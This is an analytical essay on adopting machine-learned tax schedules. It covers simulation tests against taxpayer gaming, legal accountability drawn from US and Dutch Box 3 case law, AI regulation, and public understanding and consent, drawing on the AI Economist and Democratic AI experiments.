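1. Fix the printed rates, boundaries and charging rule for the whole run, and show taxpayers the full table. Train them with several seeds until they stop finding ways to do better.
2. Give them the options that real taxpayers have, such as delaying income, relabelling costs, splitting a company or selling token products. Vary how much each option costs them, since nobody will know the true figure.
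3. Compare each person's total tax with what they would have paid on the same income spread evenly over the years.
4. Count taxpayers in narrow bands on both sides of every boundary. For a fairness tax, record what firms charge and whom they serve as well as their scores.
5. Repeat the test with half of taxpayers ignoring the boundaries, and then with 90 percent ignoring them, to cover roughly the range seen in Pakistan.

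Real people will still think of tactics that the simulation leaves out. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with human participants, some players blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers did not learn to do. The ministry could also give the draft table to a few tax accountants and pay them for every legal way they find to reduce a tax bill.

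If the test finds a problem, the ministry can change the table and repeat the test. In the two-year example, raising the rate to 50 percent on income between 160 and 510 coins removes the gain from alternating, because the builder then owes 132 coins either way. But the higher rate also gives the builder less reason to keep working after earning 160 coins. The second test would show whether the lost output does more harm than the gaming did.

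## Give reasons that a legislature, court or auditor can test

Even a thoroughly tested schedule needs somebody to defend it. A legislator may ask why the ministry chose it, an auditor whether the records support it, and a judge whether it treats similar taxpayers alike. Before publishing the rates, the ministry should know who will answer each of them, especially if a court might regard one of the rates as a punishment.

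### Who has to answer, and to whom

A tax rate involves several pairs of actor and forum, in Bovens's terms. The modellers answer to the ministry, the minister to the legislature, and the legislators to voters. The tax office must justify each bill to the person who receives it, and if that person sues, the government must defend the law in court.

How much explanation the law requires depends on who sets the rate. US courts generally uphold a tax rate that Congress enacted if they can think of a rational basis for it, whether or not Congress gave one. A federal agency that sets a rate under delegated powers must explain its choice, and a court can set the rate aside if the explanation is poor. The same learned tax schedule would need a much better explanation if the US Treasury issued it than if Congress enacted it. The EU's treaties require EU institutions to give reasons for their legal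 acts.

Voters can identify the politicians responsible for a recent Dutch tax bracket. In November 2026, the party leaders Klaver and Dassen proposed a higher tax rate on investment returns above €60,000 a year and a cut in the ordinary rate from 36 to 35.5 percent. Hart van Nederland's *Tweede Kamer stemt in met belastingvoorstel PRO en Volt* (2026) reports that 79 members of the lower house voted for the proposal. Hart van Nederland's *Meerderheid Tweede Kamer stemt in met belastingplan, inclusief miljonairstaks* (2026) reports that the whole tax plan then passed by 76 votes to 74. The €60,000 threshold may have no better derivation than a learned rate, but anyone who thinks it should be €50,000 knows which politicians to question or vote against.

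With a learned schedule, some questions have no such owner:

| Question | Who could answer |
|---|---|
| Why maximise this score? | The minister |
| Why do the brackets begin and end here? | The modellers, though "for simplicity" may be the whole answer |
| Why is the rate 35 percent and not 30? | Nobody, unless the ministry has rerun the simulation with other rates |
| Why print this training run and not another? | The modellers, if they kept a record |
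| Will real taxpayers respond like the simulated ones? | Nobody yet |

The second answer is the one Zheng and colleagues give for fixing the AI Economist's brackets in advance. The original developers may not take responsibility for real-world use at all. Salesforce states that its pandemic simulations were not designed to inform, evaluate or develop real policy. A ministry that used such a system anyway could not refer a committee's questions to its developers. It would need its own modellers who are willing to defend the simulation for that use.

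### Ordinary revenue models are opaque too

Ministries already rely on models that hardly any legislator understands. For example, in the Dutch debate over taxing investment gains only when people sell, *Council of State strongly criticises Heinen's income tax reform* (Darroch, 2026) reports an estimated short-term shortfall of €10 billion. Few of the politicians who argued about that figure could have reproduced it.

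A mistake in an ordinary revenue model does less damage to accountability, though, because it affects only the forecast, while a mistake in a planner's simulation changes the proposal itself. A forecast is also easier to check, because another institute can estimate the revenue from the same Dutch proposal and the two institutes can compare assumptions. If another institute trained its own planner, it would probably get a different tax table, and it could be hard to tell whether the simulated economy, the objective or the training had caused the difference.

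A ministry can reduce this problem by running the learned table through its existing revenue model. This gives legislators a kind of forecast they already know how to question, though it won't explain the rates. If the existing model predicts much less revenue than the planner's simulation, the minister should have to say which forecast the budget uses.

### When a tax is really a penalty

The fairness tax raises a further legal problem, because a court might treat it as a penalty. Thibodeau and colleagues call it a tax but also describe it as a schedule that "penalizes the firm based on its fairness bracket". Courts consider how a charge works as well as its name.

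The closest American precedent is *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), in which the Supreme Court struck down a tax that Congress had imposed in 1919. The tax took 10 percent of the entire annual net profit of businesses that knowingly employed children below certain ages. Drexel owed $6,312.79 for employing a boy under 14. The Court objected that an employer would pay the same for one child for a day as for 500 children for a year, that only employers who knew the child's age had to pay, and that labour inspectors helped to enforce the charge. The fairness tax has the same basic form, with a rate that depends on conduct and applies to the whole tax base.

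The Court reached the opposite result in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The law in that case required most Americans without health insurance to make a payment. The law called the payment a penalty, but the Court upheld it under Congress's power to tax. The payment could never exceed the price of insurance, it didn't depend on knowing wrongdoing, and the IRS collected it. Going without insurance had no other legal consequence, so people could lawfully choose to pay instead.

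| | Child labour charge | Health insurance payment | Fairness tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10% of all profit, however small the breach | No more than the price of insurance | Up to 80% of all profit under the five-bracket prior schedule |
| Depends on knowledge | Yes | No | No |
| Who enforces it | Tax and labour officials | The tax office | Probably the tax office and a body that measures fairness |
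| Result | Penalty | Tax | No court has decided |

The size of the charge is the fairness tax's weakest point. In the 2024 market, firm A could raise its score from 0.08 to 0.85 by giving up 0.36 of profit per consumer. The prior schedule would charge it about 2.10 for staying at 0.08, almost six times as much. Hardly any firm would choose to pay that, whereas many people could sensibly choose to pay the health insurance charge. A legislature that wants to call the charge a tax should therefore consider a lower maximum rate, since the one-firm example showed that a much lower rate may change conduct just as well.

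The charge could also duplicate another punishment. In *Department of Revenue of Montana v. Kurth Ranch* (1994), Montana tried to collect a drug tax from a family it had already convicted of growing marijuana. The Supreme Court said that a high rate and an aim to deter do not alone make a tax a punishment. But because this tax applied only to people who had committed a crime, and partly to drugs the state had already destroyed, the Court treated it as a second punishment for the same offence, which the Constitution forbids. A fairness tax would be more like Montana's if it applied only to firms already convicted of illegal discrimination. In its present form it applies to lawful pricing, which counts in its favour.

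A federal fairness tax might survive even if a court ruled that it was a penalty. That distinction mattered so much in 1922 because the Court did not let Congress regulate child labour directly. Congress now has broad power to regulate insurance and lending, so it could probably penalise firms in those markets openly. American courts also rarely treat a civil charge as criminal punishment, so the strongest protections, those for criminal defendants, might not apply.

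### What a penalty would require in Europe

European human rights law defines "criminal" more broadly. Ordinary tax disputes mostly fall outside the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. But in *Jussila v. Finland* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights applied the criminal part of that right to a surcharge of about €309 on a man who ran a car repair business. It did so because the rule applied to taxpayers generally and was meant to deter and punish rather than compensate the state for a loss, even though the amount was small and Finnish law did not classify the surcharge as criminal.

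A fairness tax also aims to deter, but a firm with a low score has broken no rule, whereas Jussila had breached a legal duty to keep proper accounts. The comparison with a pollution tax would help the government here, but it would be much weaker if the law required every firm to reach a minimum score.

If a court did treat the charge as criminal, the firm would gain several protections, and each would affect the design of the schedule:

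- **No retroactive punishment.** A planner could not choose a heavier rate after seeing the prices that firms had already charged. The government would have to publish each new table before firms set the prices it covers.
- **The presumption of innocence.** The regulator would have to prove the firm's score. If the evidence supports only a range that spans two brackets, the firm has a strong argument for the lower rate.
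- **A fair hearing.** The firm would need access to the evidence, including the data on rivals and on people who bought nothing. A regulator might find it difficult to share that data lawfully.
- **No second punishment.** The firm could object to paying both the charge and a criminal fine for the same conduct.

These protections do not always apply in full. Jussila lost his case because the Court accepted that written proceedings were enough for a minor surcharge in a dispute mostly about accounts. An 80 percent rate on a firm's profit would be much harder to call minor.

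### A Dutch tax that everyone could calculate

A readable Dutch tax schedule, designed without machine learning, has failed in court. Box 3 is the part of Dutch income tax that covers savings and investments. Since 2001, it has taxed an assumed return instead of what people actually earn. The assumed rate was originally 4 percent for everyone, which the government considered easy to achieve over several years.

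From 2017, the assumption depended on how much a person owned. As the law firm Loyens &amp; Loeff's *Hoge Raad* (2021) explains, the law assigned people a fictional mix of assets according to the size of their wealth. The brackets for 2017 were:

| Wealth above the exempt amount | Assumed savings | Assumed investments | Assumed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €75,000 | 67% | 33% | 2.87% |
| €75,000 to €975,000 | 21% | 79% | 4.60% |
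| Above €975,000 | 0% | 100% | 5.39% |

The tax was 30 percent of the assumed return, and anyone could calculate it. The brackets also had a reason behind them. The government had based the assumed asset mixes on everyone's tax filings, and richer people do, on average, invest more of their money.

A judgment by the Rechtbank Noord-Holland (2022), a district court, shows what that average could do to one person. A man born in 1947 had about €873,000 above the exempt amount, and kept about 93 percent of his taxable assets in bank accounts. The brackets treated him as if he had put about three quarters of his wealth into investments:

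- 2.87 percent of the first €75,000 is about €2,150.
- 4.60 percent of the remaining €797,796 is about €36,700.
- His assumed return was therefore €38,853, and his tax was €11,655.

He had actually earned €9,516, so the tax took his entire return and another €2,139.

Early on, the MP Pieter Omtzigt repeatedly asked whether the tax conflicted with the human rights convention (Omtzigt and Van Rij, 2022, *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (Omtzigt) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*). In August 2021, a district court found the tax discriminatory. The court noted that 40 percent of the people who paid it did not invest at all, according to a parliamentary question published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. But the court left the tax bills in place, because correcting the law would have required political choices that belonged to the legislature.

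The Supreme Court went further on 24 December 2021. It accepted that the legislature had wide discretion and had wanted a tax that was practical, realistic and productive. But it found no reasonable relationship between those aims and the inequality caused by the brackets, which treated successful investors much better than people who had earned little. The Court held that the tax violated the right to property together with the ban on discrimination whenever the assumed return exceeded the real one.

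The Court also provided a remedy, which the law firm Houthoff's *Een revolutionair arrest van de Hoge Raad* calls revolutionary in its title. The Court would normally have left such a choice to the legislature, but the legislature had been working on a replacement since 2015 and did not expect to have one before 2025. The Court therefore ordered the tax office to tax the couple in the case only on what they had actually earned. Two weeks later, the district court did the same for the man with €9,516, cutting his tax to about €2,855.

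### Why the repair failed as well

The government replaced the fictional mix with each person's actual mix of bank deposits, other assets and debts, but it still assumed a return for each category. For 2017, it assumed 0.25 percent on deposits and 5.39 percent on other assets. In the explanatory memorandum to this repair law (Tweede Kamer, *Memorie van toelichting*, 2022), the government admitted that the method was rough in some respects but judged that it would pass the convention's test.

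In a summary of its rulings of 6 June 2024, the Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad, 2024) explains that the new percentages usually worked for savers, because bank interest varies little. For other assets, the law still taxed everyone as if they had earned an average return, although some investors inevitably earn less, often much less. The Court held that anyone who proved that their real return was lower than the assumed return, by any amount, could have their tax reduced to the amount due on the real return.

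This right can only lower a person's tax. People whose real return was above the assumption do not pay more, and Darroch reports that the arrangement costs the state €3.5 billion a year. A fairness tax that relies on estimated scores could lose revenue in the same way. Suppose that 100 firms should each pay 20, but errors lead the regulator to bill half of them 30 and the other half 10. Total revenue is still 2,000. If the overcharged firms all appeal successfully, revenue falls to 1,500, because their bills drop to 20 while the undercharged firms, which have no reason to appeal, still pay 10.

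The replacement has also caused disputes. In 2022, the government planned to tax real returns from 2026. The current bill would probably start in 2029, taxing most investments when people sell them and a small group of assets on their yearly rise in value. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, criticised an earlier timetable that began in 2028 in its *Advies over de Novelle uitbreiding vermogenswinstbelasting box 3* (2026). It saw no clear justification for treating the two groups of assets differently, and reported that the temporary double system would need 252 full-time staff and cost about €31 million extra. It advised the government to start again and introduce one system in 2030.

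State Secretary Eelco Eerenberg, the minister responsible for the tax, at least defended the choice in public. He told MPs that the bill had "imperfections" and that moving quickly meant accepting them, according to Nieuws.nl's *Box 3-wet ingewikkeld* (2026). The lower house passed the bill on 12 November. At a Senate hearing summarised in Eerste Kamer's *Deskundigenbijeenkomst over novelle box 3* (2026), the tax office called 2029 realistic if the government first settled the concerns of banks and tax advisers. The Senate plans to debate the bill on 14 and 15 December, according to Eerste Kamer's *Nieuws uit de commissies van 1 december 2026* (2026).

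### What Box 3 means for a learned schedule

A readable schedule can still be unlawful because of how it treats people who differ from the average. Planners usually maximise an average or a total, which does not specifically protect these people. A ministry should therefore check for the worst individual results among the simulated taxpayers, as well as report average welfare.

A learned tax can avoid the fault in the Dutch Box 3 tax, as the AI Economist does by taxing what each worker really earns and using the same table for everyone. The Supreme Court also still allows rough assumptions if, as the government's memorandum notes, they approximate reality as well as possible. A fairness tax based on real purchase records would be easier to defend than one based on incomes guessed from customers' postcodes.

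The judges could weigh practicality and revenue against the harm because the legislature had put those aims on record. "The planner found that this table raised welfare by 12 percent" also states an aim, but it doesn't show why the aim requires one firm to pay 60 percent and a similar firm 20. Reruns with other rates could provide that evidence, but they could also weaken the government's case. If a 15 percent rate changes firms' conduct as effectively as a 60 percent rate, a court might reasonably ask why the higher rate is needed.

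### AI rules mostly apply to individual decisions

A government cannot assume that complying with AI rules will settle any of this. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include a planner, but its strictest duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses. The list includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness and several kinds of policing, but not choosing tax rates. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly delay and simplify the duties, and would not add tax design to the list.

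The list does include systems that price life and health insurance for individuals, so an insurer's pricing program could face stricter duties than the government program that sets the penalty for its prices.

US federal guidance also focuses on consequences for particular people and organisations. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, requires federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to important services. The memorandum doesn't bind Congress. If Congress let the Treasury set rates on insurers or lenders, and the Treasury simply adopted a planner's output, one could reasonably argue that the memorandum applied. The argument would be weaker if the planner supplied only one of several drafts.

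Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires an impact assessment, an explanation and a way to challenge the result when federal departments use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions. A tax rate that Parliament enacts is not an administrative decision, but the directive would probably cover a program that calculated a firm's fairness score and placed the firm in a bracket. A firm in the 60 percent bracket could then demand an explanation of its placement, but not of the rate.

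Legislators who want an explanation of the rate will therefore have to require one themselves, by refusing to consider any learned schedule submitted without the necessary documents.

### The file that should accompany the proposal

The "simulation card" that Salesforce published for its pandemic project is a useful starting point. It lists the simulation's data, intended uses, assumptions, limitations and basic performance, and defines its variables. A tax proposal needs more, because a simulation card doesn't cover who chose the policy or how anyone can contest it.

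| Item | What it should contain | A test that someone outside the ministry can run |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The full formula, every weight and limit, and who chose them | A legislator ranks pairs of small economies and compares the results with the scores |
| Data | Sources, dates, gaps, and results for separate groups | A statistician checks the figures against official data |
| Code | The simulation, training program, settings and seeds | An auditor retrains the planner and compares the tables |
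| Rejected alternatives | Other tables and objectives, their results, and why the ministry dropped them | An opposition party argues for one of them |
| Decision-maker | One name for the proposal, and one for each major technical choice | A committee calls them to give evidence |
| Review date | When the rates expire, and the predictions they should have met by then | An audit office compares the predictions with what happened |
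| Route of appeal | How to contest a score, a bill and the schedule itself | A taxpayer uses it |

Results for separate groups are easy to leave out. Salesforce's outside assessors warned that data without details such as race, gender and age can hide harm to particular groups. If a ministry lacks those details, it should say so in the file rather than report only an average.

Access to the code may be the hardest item to agree on. Salesforce asked people who wanted its code for their name, employer and intended use, and made them accept a code of conduct. That was sensible for a research project that officials might misuse, but a government should not decide who may examine the basis of a tax law. The main drawback of open code is that firms can use it to search for loopholes. They would do much of that with the published table anyway, and the tax office can still keep secret how it chooses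 whom to audit.

The list of rejected alternatives can be useful. In its 2022 memorandum, the Dutch government recorded that it had considered letting taxpayers prove their real returns and had decided against it. Two years later, the Supreme Court gave taxpayers that right. Because the government had published the alternative, anyone could see that it had known about this option and rejected it.

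The named decision-maker should be able to change the schedule. An official who can only report what the planner produced will have to refer most questions to the modellers. In most countries, the minister should sign for the whole proposal, and a senior analyst should answer in public for the simulation but not have to defend the objective, which is a political choice.

The rates should lapse at the review date unless the legislature renews them. Otherwise, a busy parliament can leave a doubtful schedule in force for years, as happened with Box 3. Three years would be a reasonable first period, since taxpayers in Pakistan took at least that long to adjust to the thresholds there. The ministry should also name a result that would trigger an earlier review, such as a rise in the share of poorer people who buy no insurance.

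An appeals process has to cover both the facts and the law. A firm might dispute its score, or it might accept the score but argue that the 60 percent rate is disproportionate. The tax office can correct a score, but only a court or the legislature can deal with an unlawful rate.

The law should also settle in advance who benefits from a successful challenge. After the ruling of December 2021, the Dutch government upheld all the objections in the mass proceedings together. But in 2022 the Supreme Court decided that the state did not have to compensate people who had objected too late, although they had paid under the same unlawful rules (Perdaems, 2022, *Geen box 3 compensatie voor belastingplichtigen die te laat bezwaar maakten*). A statute for a learned schedule could prevent this by requiring the tax office to recalculate every bill in a bracket once a court finds that bracket's rate unlawful.

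## Find out whether the public will understand and accept the schedule

Specialists will read the file that accompanies a learned schedule, but most taxpayers will see only the rates or their own bill. To find out how they will react, a ministry has to ask them separate questions about understanding, agreement and acceptance:

- What would you owe under this schedule, and how much would you keep if you earned a little more?
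- Do you want this schedule?
- Should the government be allowed to choose rates this way, even if you dislike the result?

Any combination of answers is possible. A Dutch saver could calculate a Box 3 bill to the euro and still take the government to court over it. Someone whose party lost an election may dislike a new tax but accept parliament's right to impose it. Another person may be pleased with a lower bill but object that a program set the rate.

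### How people read a table of rates

Many people misunderstand even an ordinary income tax. Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020), in *Measuring “Schmeduling”*, used financial incentives to get careful forecasts of the US federal income tax schedule. They estimate that 43 percent of the population uses a shortcut called "ironing", which treats the schedule as a straight line based on one's own average rate. For example, someone who pays 15 percent of their income in tax assumes they would pay 15 percent of any extra income. They found no evidence of the opposite mistake, in which people apply their marginal rate to everything they earn.

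When rates only rise with income, a person's average rate is never above their marginal rate. People who iron therefore err in one direction, by expecting to keep too much of any extra income. When rates rise and fall, they can err in either direction. The table uses the made-up schedule from the two-year example, with rates of 30, 10, 50 and 10 percent:

| Income in coins | Tax | Average rate | Rate on the next coin |
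|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 15% | 50% |
| 100 | 36 | 36% | 50% |
| 160 | 66 | 41% | 10% |
| 300 | 80 | 27% | 10% |

A builder with 300 coins who irons expects to lose 27 percent of the next coin but loses only 10 percent. The low rate gives skilled builders a reason to keep working, but this builder wouldn't notice it. The US federal rates would also take about 80 coins from an income of 300, so the two schedules would look the same to the builder, who would keep 90 percent of the next coin under the learned schedule and 65 percent under the US rates.

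The AI Economist's simulated workers learn from the coins they actually receive, so a planner trained on them may overestimate the effect of a low top rate. High earners can hire accountants, which should reduce the problem for them. Someone earning 40 coins probably can't, and would find out only after taking on extra work that they keep less of the pay than they expected.

A ministry could add two columns to the table of rates, one showing the total tax at several incomes and the other showing how much of the next 100 euros a person would keep. It could then give the original table to one group and the longer table to another, and compare their calculations. A fairness tax needs its own test, because readers who know how marginal rates work may wrongly assume that a 30 percent rate applies to only part of a firm's profit.

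### Why people support a tax

People can learn how a tax works without changing their minds about it. *Understanding Tax Policy* (Stantcheva, 2021) surveyed 2,784 US residents about income tax and another 2,360 about estate tax in early 2019. Some of them, chosen at random, first watched a short educational video. One video explained who gains and loses from redistribution, another explained how taxes can discourage work and encourage evasion, and a third covered both and the trade-off between them.

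People who watched the income tax version of the video about economic costs became more likely to think that high taxes hurt the economy, but their support for progressive taxes did not change significantly. The redistribution video raised support by about 23 percent of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The combined video, which included all the economic costs, still raised it by about 18 percent of that gap.

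A minister who advertises a learned schedule's gain in output may therefore persuade people that the gain is real without winning their support, because they are likely to care more about who pays. In Stantcheva's survey, 64 percent thought the middle class paid more than its fair share of tax, a view that both parties' supporters broadly shared. Only 20 percent thought high earners did. People would be less inclined at first to support a schedule with its highest marginal rates on middle incomes, like the AI Economist's in the four-worker economy, even if its rebates left most people better off.

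Tacchetti and colleagues also doubt that the AI Economist's rates would be politically acceptable, describing them as above 50 percent at every income and as high as 80 percent on lower incomes. This is their political judgement rather than a survey finding, but Stantcheva's figures make it plausible.

Trust in government accounted for 23 percent of the gap between Democrats and Republicans over income tax, compared with 7 percent for the belief that higher taxes hurt the economy. Support also depended on how the government would spend the money. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans supported more spending on schools for children from low-income families, even if it meant higher taxes. A ministry should therefore explain where the revenue goes as prominently as the rates.

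These results concern progressive taxes in general, and Stantcheva measured opinions in the same survey that showed people the videos. The results don't show how people would react to a particular learned schedule after months of political argument.

### An experiment that measured coins

In their 2020 experiment with human players, Zheng and colleagues measured how the players' small economies performed. They did not report whether any players understood the Camelback schedule or wanted to keep it.

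The players came from a pool of about 300 people in the United States who had already practised the game. Each group of four played under no tax, the US federal rates, the Saez rates and Camelback, in random order. Players earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour, with a bonus that rose with their coins and fell with their effort.

The screen showed players the tax schedule, their current rate, and how many more houses they could profitably build in that tax year. Zheng and colleagues found that the house count helped players understand the economy and made the results less variable. Including it was sensible for an economic experiment, but it also let players respond well to Camelback without being able to understand the schedule, and taxpayers have no such aid.

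The researchers also dropped 14 of the 125 games because total output was below 1,000 coins, after finding signs of lost connections and idle players. A tax that confused people or discouraged them from working could also reduce output, so a reviewer should ask how many of the dropped games were played under each tax. Camelback's advantage on equality times productivity was statistically significant only against having no tax.

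In an exit survey, players answered questions about their strategy, why they thought they had won or lost, and what had confused them. A ministry that repeats the experiment should publish those answers, remove the counter of profitable houses, and ask players which schedule they would choose for another game.

### A rule trained to win votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) uses people's votes as the objective. Its game has four players and lasts ten rounds. In each round, one "head" player receives 10 coins, and three "tail" players each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Everyone privately decides how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule divides it among the players.

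Suppose the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail player contributes all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, which three standard rules would divide like this:

| Rule | Shares depend on | Head player | Each tail player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing (equal shares) | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

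Each rule has a drawback. Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute, so they earn more by contributing nothing and sharing in what the others put in. The libertarian rule removes that incentive but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, if everyone contributes everything, the head player contributes 10 coins and gets back 8.8.

The researchers trained a fourth rule as follows:

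1. They collected about 4,000 sets of data from earlier players and trained neural networks to imitate how people contributed.
2. They made each simulated player more likely to vote for a rule that paid them more relative to their starting coins.
3. A reinforcement learning program adjusted its own rule to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament.
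4. New groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again for money.

The learned rule is similar to the liberal egalitarian one, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. It won a majority in each comparison:

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 (66%) |
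| Libertarian | 450 of 740 (61%) |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 421 of 736 (57%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,768 (54%) |
| Human referees, trained for about an hour and paid £2 per vote | 62% |

Koster and colleagues give a total of 1,744 votes in the liberal egalitarian comparison, but the separate counts in their preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, add up to 1,768.

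The separate counts also show that the learned rule lost to the liberal egalitarian rule, by 162 votes to 210, when the tail players had only 2 coins each. Koster and colleagues combined this case with the next most unequal one and found no reliable difference, but they used a one-tailed test, which can detect only a win for the learned rule. The loss could still be due to chance, since people in the same group tend to vote alike. Even so, where inequality was greatest, players were at least as happy with the liberal egalitarian rule, which can be stated in one sentence, as with the learned rule.

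### How well the players could understand it

Because the program has no memory, its rule depends only on the players' starting coins and what they contribute in the current round. Koster and colleagues could therefore draw the rule as a chart of the head player's share. They admit it is more complicated than the three standard rules but say it is "still possible to verbalize".

The chart averages the contributions of the three tail players, so it doesn't show what happens when one of them contributes everything and another contributes nothing. A generous player would want to know this. A full description would have to cover such cases for every set of starting coins.

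The players received no description of the rules and learned about each one by seeing what it paid them and the others in every round. Afterwards, they rated the learned rule as more "transparent or predictable" than the strict egalitarian rule, which always divides the fund equally. Koster and colleagues call this result "perhaps incongruous". Players may have given the rule they preferred better marks on every question. A high rating for transparency is poor evidence that people understand a rule. Asking them to predict the next payout would be a better test.

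### Votes in a game and informed consent

Someone who gives informed consent knows what they are agreeing to and can refuse. The players partly met this standard. They had tried both rules for ten rounds and seen every payout, so they knew more about the rules' effects than most voters know about the effects of a tax bill. They also knew that their votes would count. If three of the four voted for a rule, the group had a 75 percent chance of playing under it again.

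But the players knew the rules only as "referee A" and "referee B", and nobody told them that a program had designed one of the two. They had consented to take part in a study, which is different from consenting to let a program divide their money. The best predictor of a player's vote was which referee they thought would make them personally better off, although their views on fairness and cooperation also mattered.

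The votes are therefore good evidence that most players liked the results, but little evidence of whether they accepted how the researchers made the rule. A bare majority also leaves many people unpersuaded, and in the closest comparison 46 percent voted for the rival. Players could leave after half an hour, but people outvoted on a national tax would remain subject to it.

Koster and colleagues say that their work does not support "AI government", and that elected representatives should decide which policies to adopt. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, add that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They also describe a later version that starts from a random rule and improves it over about seven rounds in which real people play and vote. The resulting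 rule beat strong human-designed rules, but they warn that people may try to manipulate the next rule if they know their behaviour will train it.

In a stronger test of consent, researchers would explain both rules in words, tell players who designed them, and give players time to argue before they vote. Koster and colleagues note that people sometimes behave differently when they read a description of a rule instead of learning it from experience. The result could also depend on the wording, so a ministry should let opponents of the schedule write one of the descriptions.

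### When people know that a program chose the rates

Players might have preferred a human referee if they had known which one was human. Koster and colleagues leave this open, and point out that people often trust AI with tasks that seem too complex for humans. People might prefer either an AI or a human to design a tax schedule, since setting rates involves both difficult calculations and political choices.

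Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people may respond very differently to automated systems than to mechanisms designed by humans. A ministry can measure the difference by showing the same schedule to several random groups. It could tell one group that economists designed the schedule, another that a program did, and a third that a program proposed it and parliament then changed and approved it. Because the rates would be identical, any difference in support would come from what each group was told about how the schedule was made.

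People may go along with a request even if the reason for it contains almost no information. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed to a request without a reason, and 93 percent agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies", nearly as many as when the person claimed to be in a rush. With 20 pages, the empty reason had no effect, but the real one still helped, which suggests that people judge reasons more critically when a request inconveniences them more.

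A ministry gives the public almost no reason for a tax rate when it says, "The rate is 35 percent because the program found it to be optimal." If the ministry finds that this sentence increases public trust, it has learned very little about whether the rate is justified. The ministry should also test an explanation written for a different schedule. If people find the wrong explanation just as convincing, their trust doesn't depend on what the explanation says.

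### Firms that have to pay

A firm in a high bracket of the fairness tax has more reason than most voters to study the schedule, and more money to fight it. Thibodeau and colleagues expected brackets linked to a penalty to be hard to accept, but they didn't ask any firms. A firm may lower its prices because the tax makes that profitable and still regard the tax as illegitimate. It would then be more likely to appeal, lobby for repeal, or look for cheap ways to improve its score without serving anyone better.

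Research suggests that people who lose a case care a good deal about how the authority treated them. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Their views of the police and courts depended more on whether the procedures seemed fair than on whether they got the result they wanted.

The same could apply to a tax. Suppose a regulator changes how it calculates fairness scores, applies the new method to earlier years, and bills an insurer for the difference with interest. The insurer may fight that bill even if it would have paid the same amount without complaint under a method announced in advance.

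Companies may care less than individuals about respectful treatment and more about whether their rivals face the same charge. But they would probably also value a penalty they can see and avoid, as players could in Democratic AI. A player who contributed too little got almost nothing back, could see this on the screen straight away, and could contribute more in the next round. A firm, however, may be unable to predict its bracket or see how the regulator worked it out, because its fairness score depends partly on its rivals' prices and on people who didn't buy from any firm.

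The game also shows how a party can react to a rule that takes too much from it. When starting coins were unequal, the rule trained on self-interested players gave most of the fund to the three tail players. The head player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the majority the rule favoured. An insurer facing a heavy penalty could similarly leave the market or stop selling to the group whose purchases lower its score.

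A government could find out how firms will react by calculating their scores for a year and sending them bills they do not have to pay. It should ask each firm's pricing manager to predict the score beforehand, check the data afterwards, and name a change that would move the firm to a lower rate. It should also ask whether the firm would accept the same method if a rival received the higher bill. If most firms in a bracket can't say what they would need to change, the government should revise the score before it charges anyone.
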